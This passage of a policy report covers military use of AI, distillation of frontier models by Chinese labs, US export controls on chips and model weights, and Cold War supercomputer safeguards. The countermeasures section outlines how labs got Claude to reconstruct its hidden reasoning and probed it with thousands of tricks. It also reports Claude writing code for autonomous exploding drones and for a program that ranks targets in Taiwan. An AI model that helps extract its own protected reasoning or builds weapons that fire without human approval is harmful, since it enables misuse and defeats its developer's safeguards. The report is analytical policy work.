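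Flying is even harder to learn from text. Suppose a student model is trained on a thousand perfect approaches to a target. On its first real flight it drifts two metres to the left, a position that never occurred in the examples, so its next command is a guess that may take it further off course. Engineers can fix this by having the teacher model repeatedly correct the student while it is off course. A cloud model that takes seconds to reply is poorly suited to this, and a flight simulator can do the job thousands of times faster.

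A Russian project that Anthropic discovered in 2026 shows how builders get around the problem. A small team, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that could choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained a classifier for the drones' vision on Ukrainian combat footage taken from the internet. Claude wrote code for guidance and coordination, which the team tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards before Anthropic banned its accounts. Anthropic did not report that any drone had flown with the code.

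Chinese defence researchers have also used Claude directly, which requires no distillation. One researcher, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had Claude build a program that ranks radars and missile sites for attack. Partway through the work, the researcher changed the program's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The finished program is ordinary software that keeps working after the AI developer closes the user's account.

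Distilled text would be better suited to training a small onboard language model that interprets a drone's orders or decides every few seconds whether it should search, attack or return. The Russian team planned a model roughly like this. A small model trained on a frontier model's reasoning might do this job better than an ordinary small model, but no public test has compared them.

### Countermeasures

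The simplest defence is to check who is opening an account. Anthropic bans users in China and can demand proof of identity when it suspects a resale. But resellers keep thousands of accounts in reserve, some opened with stolen cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found vendors openly selling access to Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions.

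Providers also look for suspicious patterns. A single request for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such traffic and shares technical indicators with other AI companies. An expert quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought more such sharing could help.

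So far these measures have not reduced the traffic. Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges to four companies between May and July, nearly 12 times the total in its February disclosure, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. Detection works best against large campaigns. A military team that needs a thousand examples for one narrow task, about as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used, could collect them through a reseller in an afternoon and look like any other busy customer.

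Since reasoning is the most valuable part of the output, companies hide it. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers find the original later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the text before Claude's reasoning, a common way to expose it, but has published no figures on the effect. Chinese military researchers have the same worry about their own models. In January, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to mask what a model's public answers reveal about its internal logic.

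The three US agencies suggested a more aggressive method, in which providers subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Training on those answers could waste months of a rival's work. The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

Withholding a model has the best record of preventing distillation, but it also denies the model to legitimate customers. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Strong filters on a public model can have a similar effect in a narrow area. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose protections it considered weaker.

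Legal remedies are still tentative. A scholar at Xiangtan University, whose work Cheung describes, examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and concluded that their bans on distillation are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects the wording of an answer and not the ability behind it. In April a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions could hurt a company like Alibaba, which has customers and investors abroad, but would have little effect on Unit 96941, which does no business in the United States and already has its student model.

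## US export controls on model weights and AI chips

A company can ban accounts and sue over its terms of use, but a government can make it an offence to send weights or chips abroad without permission. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In January 2025, it adopted its only rule on where companies may keep model weights, but it never enforced it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

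The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The rule added an entry for model weights, number 4E091, to the list of controlled goods. It covered closed models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). BIS used training computation as a rough proxy for ability. It did not control smaller models because companies already stored them around the world. An H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, which is realistic for training, 30,000 of them would reach the threshold in a little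 over three months.

A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and for most countries BIS would normally refuse. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies based in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Britain, hold the weights without a licence almost anywhere except China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Two more exceptions covered only chips. One was for manufacturers and warehouses, and the other let a customer buy up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year.

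BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since anyone could download the better model instead of stealing the weaker one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time anyone, including a Chinese company, published a better open one. In late 2026, it would have covered only closed models stronger than Kimi, which is a few months behind the best of them.

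Weights held abroad under the exception had to sit on dedicated machines in windowless server rooms, with either guards on patrol day and night or an alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. An outside assessor had to certify the site every year. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If the whole file could leak through a connection in six months or less, that connection could offer only a narrow service, such as answering questions. A trillion weights at 16 bits each fill two terabytes, which puts that threshold at about one megabit a second.

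Those conditions protected the model weights from theft but did little to control how customers used the model. BIS deliberately put no new limits on network access so that foreigners could keep using American models. In effect, the rule was a legally binding cloud-only restriction, and it had the same weakness. A foreign army that got past the developer's checks could still ask the model for help or collect its answers for distillation.

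Nearly every model that fits on a small drone would also have fallen below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A small model distilled from a controlled one would probably have fallen below the threshold too, because BIS did not count the work of collecting and preparing training data.

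### How the rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

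The announcement did not repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later, as the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) pointed out. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the press release was itself a rule and that the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

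The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips deleted entry 4E091 and put no other control on weights in its place. General embargoes still apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea, but developers now mostly decide for themselves whether to keep a frontier model's weights in American data centres.

### What the chip thresholds catch

The US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the first chip controls in October 2022 partly because it expected foreign armed forces to use advanced AI for planning, logistics and faster decisions, and for autonomous systems that handle radar and jamming. The controls target the chips that companies use by the thousand to train large models or serve them to many users.

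BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = R × b

R is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The strictest category of chip controls covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of chip area. Without that density test, a manufacturer could sell several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. A second category, with lighter controls, covers some chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800.

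Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits. The 2022 thresholds depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China until BIS dropped that criterion in 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below a limit of 2,400. The H20 was poor for training but good for inference because it had faster memory than the H100, which a threshold based on calculations per second did not measure. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

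| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance measures, more countries, and coverage of Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced |
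| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences |
| November 2026 | Controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely |

Unlike most of the other changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened controls. BIS had normally refused licences for chips as powerful as the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that BIS now considers each application if the exporter can show that American customers have enough chips and a US laboratory has tested the shipment. The text in the Federal Register also caps sales of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold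 for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It calculates that a hypothetical delivery of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether Chinese companies could buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The May guidance addressed this uncertainty. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the question was whether some had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS said the 2023 licence requirement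 had remained in force throughout.

### Computers small enough for a drone

The computers that drones carry have far lower TPP scores than data-centre chips. The table applies the TPP formula to Nvidia's published specifications. It follows BIS in leaving out the doubling of performance that Nvidia advertises for data with many zeros.

| Chip or computer | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 |
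| Jetson Thor | 4,100 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 1,100 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 270 |

The Orin Nano scores less than a fifth of the lowest threshold. The Thor comes much closer, but the controls exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres unless their TPP reaches 4,800. A Thor successor with 20 per cent more computing power could therefore lose the exemption.

If BIS lowered the threshold enough to cover the Orin Nano, it would also cover the best phone processors, which score about the same. Licensing phones would be a huge task, and it would barely affect drones whose tracking software can run on a Raspberry Pi.

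Sanctions have not kept onboard AI out of Russian weapons, though they probably make the parts more expensive and the supply less regular. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have banned exports of most electronics to Russia, including many parts far too weak to count as AI chips. Nvidia computers still turned up in the V2U drone and in a Shahed. At $249 each, 10,000 of Nvidia's Orin Nanos cost about $2.5 million. That is a small order for an electronics wholesaler, and a buyer in Hong Kong can say the parts are for delivery robots.

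### Renting chips from afar

A Chinese company that could not import H100 chips could still rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. It would send its data and code there, train its model and download the finished weights. The controls on shipment did not stop this because the chips never entered China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tries to close this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The rule also covers data centres that supply foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter that avoids asking still risks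 breaking the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total TPP above 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, which at the earlier rate would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the limit covers much more than frontier training. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting one customer's job between linked sites. But a customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Training one large model this way would be awkward, but the customer could easily run many copies of a finished model.

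The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's statements about whether past arrangements were legal are open to dispute.

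Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for systems that recommend products and posts. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it aimed to bring controls on remote use into line with those on physical shipment. BIS had kept the chips out of China but found that Chinese companies could still get much of the benefit over a network. The cloud-only restriction in OpenAI's agreement deliberately leaves that same route open, since the customer is supposed to use the model remotely.

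### Chips compared with weights

A chip is much easier to control than a file. Nvidia knows how many it has made, and nobody can copy one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs more than ten megawatts of electricity and a lot of cooling equipment, which is visible from space. Owners also have to buy new chips when old ones fail, whereas stolen weights last indefinitely and fit on a few hard drives.

The government also has stronger enforcement tools than a company. OpenAI can end its contract or go to court if the Pentagon breaches it. BIS can fine exporters, refer cases for criminal prosecution and cut a foreign data centre off from future chips. It also claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology. Anthropic's power over Claude similarly lay mainly in withholding the next version, but the Pentagon replaced Claude in about six months. A data centre that loses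 access to Nvidia chips has much worse alternatives.

Export controls, however, are aimed at foreigners and do not limit the American military, because a sale to the Pentagon is not an export and an exception covers much of what the US government sends abroad for its own use. To keep a model out of American weapons, the public has to rely on a contract such as OpenAI's, the Pentagon's own policy or a new law from Congress.

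### Whether the chip controls work

The clearest evidence that the controls have had an effect is the size of China's data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in the country. They counted the cooling units in satellite pictures and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then estimated which chips filled the buildings from Huawei's chip sales.

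The Chinese data centre at Horinger is estimated to have about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, though this estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger's central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

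Huawei's chip production is a better measure than any single site. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei further behind, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. These figures are hard to reconcile, but both imply that Huawei cannot replace Nvidia soon.

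High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output, and smuggling could not easily make up the shortage. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will produce for it in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. By then, each chip's performance will matter more, because Huawei is stuck with older manufacturing methods. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also have unreliable, poorly documented software, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

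Huawei is still making progress. It now links up to 15,488 chips into one cluster, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip. But Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. Beijing has added to that demand by discouraging companies from buying some Nvidia products, so the shortage is not entirely due to US export controls.

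The remote-access rule may hurt Chinese developers more than earlier controls did, because those that train on rented chips abroad would plausibly slow down if they lost access to them. The effect will probably be small until February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends.

So far, the shortage of chips has not left Chinese models far behind. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best public closed models by about three months. Rented chips, distillation and efficient training methods probably explain part of why the gap is so small. China may be further behind in how many users it can serve, or how many AI agents it can run at once, than in the quality of its best model.

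Smuggling has also helped China get advanced chips, though nobody knows how much. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with false paperwork. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, a small fraction of what Horinger holds. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Depending on where in that range the true number falls, smuggling could be a minor source of China's advanced chips or one of its main ones.

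The Chinese military can manage with far fewer chips. In *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu (2022) found only 97 individual AI chips in the public purchase records they examined, which predate the controls. American companies had designed nearly all of those chips. The 2025 Reuters review that found the DeepSeek tenders also found military bodies still seeking export-controlled Nvidia chips. Reuters could not establish whether the chips in use had arrived before the restrictions. The requests suggest that the military still preferred American hardware, but they are weak evidence that it could get it.

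A server with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model at four bits per weight. A military headquarters that wanted to use Kimi for planning would need one such server, or a somewhat larger one with Huawei's chips. Export controls that leave China with a fraction of America's computing power can slow the training of its next frontier model, but they cannot realistically prevent its military from using an existing open-weight model.

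### Checking where a chip is

BIS usually learns that a chip has moved only from paperwork, inspections or informants. A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by answering a message. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

d ≤ 100 × t

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the chip and a trusted server, and t is the time in milliseconds until the reply arrives. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than is physically possible. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key that never leaves it, or the smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer in its place.

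The Diffusion Rule mentioned these measurements, called ping times, as one way for certain data-centre operators to show that their chips had stayed in the approved country. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check can help an honest data centre prove its compliance, but a smuggler would not install the software.

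A compulsory location check would need a way to enforce reporting, such as making a chip stop working if it fails to report. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches, partly because hackers could abuse them. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, so a kill switch could also reduce its sales. Ping times are less useful near a border, where a slightly slow reply could come from either side. They also don't show who is using the chip, so the Malaysian data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese company would pass every test.

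### Tying weights to approved hardware

A similar method could protect weights. The developer encrypts the file and keeps the key on its own server. To load the model, a chip signs a statement that identifies itself and the software it is running. The server checks the statement and, if the chip and software are approved, sends the key to a protected part of the chip, which decrypts the weights where the computer's owner cannot read them.

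Nvidia has built much of the necessary technology, called confidential computing, into its data-centre chips since the H100. The Diffusion Rule's storage conditions called for measures against tampering but did not require confidential computing. Its main weakness, as with a captured drone, is that an attacker may have physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that let them forge the signed statements, including some that protected work on Nvidia's chips. Such an attack is difficult in a guarded data centre.

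For a developer worried about its own government, the harder question is who holds the key. If OpenAI ran the key server, it could stop its model from starting anywhere by refusing the next request for the key. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this kind of kill switch, and Trump's June memorandum seeks to rule them out. Chips in a classified cloud cut off from the internet could not reach OpenAI's server anyway, so cleared staff would have to run a key server inside the network. If those staff answered to the department, OpenAI would have only the control over the model that its contract gave it.

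## Supercomputers sold under supervision during the Cold War and after

In the 1980s the United States let a few foreign buyers purchase its most powerful computers on condition that each machine stayed at a named site, was used only for approved work and remained open to checks. This is the closest precedent for a cloud-only restriction, because buyers could use the computer but could not move it or choose freely what to use it for. The US government was the supervisor in those sales, whereas in OpenAI's agreement it is the customer.

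Western governments coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which kept lists of goods that needed approval before sale to communist countries. It had 17 members but was not based on a treaty, and only the United States also controlled the resale of its goods between foreign countries, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

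Japan began making supercomputers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 it agreed with the United States to coordinate sales of them to nearly all other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that this worked until the mid-to-late 1980s because the machines were large, few in number and dependent on long-term support from the manufacturer. These traits made it hard for a buyer to hide a supercomputer or keep it running without help.

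### A Cray for the Indian weather service

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (Christian Science Monitor, December 1986) reports that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, so over half of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready.

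The same machine could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union, so American officials worried about both Indian bomb work and Soviet access to the technology.

The United States and India were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. The United States reportedly wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, but dropped both demands after India objected that they infringed its sovereignty. In a letter delivered in March 1987, now in the National Security Archive, President Reagan reminded Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi that the sale depended on the safeguards agreement their officials had negotiated in December.

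India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In October 1987 the United States approved the sale of the one-processor X-MP/14 instead, for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. K. Natwar Singh, an Indian foreign affairs minister, told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that the larger model was "not considered releasable", but that the smaller one contained exactly the same technology and identical processors.

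The smaller computer India received could therefore run the same calculations as the larger one, but more slowly. A calculation that took a day on the larger machine might take two on the smaller one. A weapons designer could accept that delay, so only the safeguards could keep nuclear work off the computer.

### How the safeguards worked

The governments kept the details of their tentative agreement secret. A later template, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, shows what such a deal can contain, although India's terms may have been different. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry them or for other listed purposes. It keeps the machine in a secure building under round-the-clock monitoring, gives passwords only to approved users, and stores usage logs for at least two years. It may not move or upgrade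 the computer without permission. American officials may inspect at short notice, read the logs and analyse any program that has run.

The template also bars remote access unless the bureau authorises it, but it defines access narrowly. A person has "computational access" if they can create, load or execute a program, but not if they only enter data into an approved one, such as a bank's payment system. That distinction is sensible when each program does one job, since a weather program can only model the weather. It would be much less useful for a language model, a single program that can summarise a report or rank targets depending on what the user types.

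The Cray in Delhi stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), an article in an Indian environmental magazine. This need not contradict the earlier concession, because Americans could have guarded the machine while Indians operated it.

There is also some evidence that the guards and rules stopped people. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes Indian press reports from May 1992 that the weather computer's keepers had turned away aeronautical engineers who tried to use it for "urgent calculations." The engineers were working on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's officials cited the story because they wanted to sell India another machine, but the Indian newspapers had published it as a complaint about American highhandedness and had no reason to exaggerate how well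 the safeguards worked.

The engineers asked openly, though. A scientist with a valid password who disguised a weapons calculation as weather research would have been much harder to catch, and these accounts don't show whether anyone tried this.

### India's own supercomputer

While the weather service worked under these conditions, the Indian government was paying for a machine that no foreign country could supervise. It founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a computer with a peak speed above one billion operations a second. C-DAC delivered the first, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work, according to its *Supercomputing in India*.

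A Cray relied on one or a few very fast custom processors, while PARAM linked as many as 256 small ones, each of which worked on part of the problem. These were transputers, British chips with built-in connections that made them easy to join. In *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper, Goodman, Levin and colleagues concluded that governments could not easily control such parts, because the manufacturer had already made more than a million transputers and the main distributor had an office in India. They thought governments could still control the software for large parallel machines reasonably well, because it took far more effort to develop than the hardware.

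The dates complicate C-DAC's account that India built a supercomputer because the United States had denied it one. Washington had approved the weather Cray before C-DAC existed. The failed sale was of a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray applied for that licence in 1990, and India gave up waiting in December 1992, well over a year after the first PARAM. Still, the institute had wanted a supercomputer since the mid-1980s, so earlier frustration may have played a part. Vijay Bhatkar, who led the PARAM project, told CrazyEngineers that the story had "almost become like a legend".

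The limits on use had a more direct effect. Martin and Raghuram report that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, and a defence research group each built supercomputers because the United States had blocked the use of Crays in nuclear and space research. The safeguards kept weapons scientists from using the weather computer, but also gave them a reason to build computers that had no safeguards.

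Accounts differ on how good the Indian machines were. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and cost $350,000 compared with $10 million for the Cray. The comparison is probably between theoretical peak speeds, which overstate the performance of parallel computers. The PARAM 8000 sustained only about a tenth to a fifth of its peak speed, because its processors spent time waiting for one another's results.

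A fairer test came when engineers adapted some of the weather service's Cray programs to run on PARAM and two other Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the PARAM version, said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Bhatkar replied that PARAM had met the benchmarks even though the program was written for a Cray. Neither was neutral, since Bhasin had by then joined Cray's parent company and Bhatkar ran C-DAC. The Bhabha centre's plans are better evidence. In 1996 it already had its own supercomputers running, but it was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs that would otherwise have required modifying its parallel machines. PARAM and the other Indian machines could replace a Cray for some work, but evidently not for all.

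### The rising thresholds

Regulators used MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, to separate supercomputers from ordinary computers, and had to keep raising the limit.

| Date | Limit or rule |
|---|---|
| Before late 1993 | A supercomputer is anything above 195 MTOPS |
| Late 1993 | The definition rises to 2,000 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | The licensing limit falls to 1,500 after lobbying by arms control officials |
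| January 1996 | Licences start at 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India; at 10,000 in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America; no limit for close allies |
| November 1997 | Congress requires exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the Russia and China group |

By 1993 the old limit covered workstations, the desktop computers used by engineers, which sold about 500,000 units a year. IBM was advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. A few years earlier, the US government had considered the two-processor version of that Cray too powerful to sell to India.

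Faster chips explain only part of the increase. The 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Russia was 36 times the 1993 definition of a supercomputer, and no processor improved that much in under three years. Engineers could also link more processors together, and computer companies had lobbied hard for looser rules. Johnston describes the Clinton administration's early years as an almost unbroken run of victories for the companies' side.

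The administration based the 1996 change largely on a Stanford University study, which argued that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the congressional auditors at GAO, found no empirical evidence in the study for either claim. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to America's. Russia, China and India could make only small numbers of weaker computers, and GAO concluded that they could not readily buy a machine above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. A companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), adds that American exporters could not name any sale there that they had lost to a foreign competitor.

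The Commerce Department replied that counting foreign suppliers was a Cold War way of thinking. GAO was right that the government had acted on thin evidence, and GAO's figures suggest that the controls on complete machines still had some effect in 1998. But buyers who could not get a complete machine were increasingly able to assemble one, and GAO listed clusters of personal computers as a long-term problem.

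The Bush administration made the same argument in 2002, when it raised the limits again. It expected systems with 32 ordinary Intel processors to become widely available, but GAO again found the increase inadequately justified, as IT World Canada reported. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure and concentrated on what the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) called a "controllable class of high end proprietary computer systems". In doing so, the government came close to admitting that it could no longer control computers built from common parts. Current US controls on AI chips avoid some of this difficulty because they apply to the chip as well as the finished computer.

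### The sales to Russian weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules also left exporters, rather than the government, to decide whether a sale needed a licence. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. An exporter could sell a machine of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Russian buyer without a licence if it believed the buyer was a civilian.

Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, first tried to buy American computers openly. Two manufacturers applied for licences in autumn 1995, and according to press reports the computers were meant for monitoring pollution. Harold Johnson of GAO told a congressional subcommittee in April 1997 that the US government had returned the applications because it knew too little about how the laboratories would use the machines.

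In February 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, announced that his ministry had American supercomputers anyway. Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray the year before, had sold computers rated at about 4,500 MTOPS to the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence. The company said the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science. It had not realised that its customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was Chelyabinsk-70 under another name. Johnston points out that the institute's own website mentioned the design of nuclear explosives, and that a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons facility.

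Mikhailov boasted that the computers were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. Johnson estimated that the laboratory could combine them into a cluster of about 9,000 MTOPS, or 14,000 with other purchases Mikhailov had mentioned. The larger figure was twice the limit for a civilian buyer. Licensing each computer would not have prevented this unless the rules also covered the clusters an owner could build.

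An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO linked the case to the sale of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The fine may have deterred other companies, but the Russians already had the computers. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which campaigned for tighter controls, told Congress that the government would probably not have known about the sales if Mikhailov had not bragged to the press.

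### Why inspection stopped working

Congress responded in 1997 by requiring officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to the group of countries that included Russia and China. The government fell behind at once, and in a later report with the same title, GAO counted 390 such exports in fiscal year 1998 but only 104 completed visits.

GAO found that even a completed visit confirmed only where a computer was, not what it was doing. Officials from the US weapons laboratories said that an owner could easily conceal how a machine was being used, and that the inspectors had no training in computers. Experts could have examined the internal records, but this was expensive and intrusive. The Commerce Department had the power to demand logs, visit at short notice and monitor machines remotely. Its officials said that they no longer reviewed logs and did not use the other two powers,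 and that monitoring was ultimately the exporter's job.

Some governments also refused visits by American inspectors. China allowed none until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany kept the inspectors out but did the checks themselves and shared the results.

A computer could also be upgraded after delivery. Johnston cites reports that China bought machines of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit, and added circuit boards to make them faster. GAO asked government agencies for evidence of illegal upgrades by countries of concern, but they had none. However, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*, IBM itself upgraded a computer at an Indian institute twice in 1997 without a licence, from 1.4 billion to 5.8 billion operations a second.

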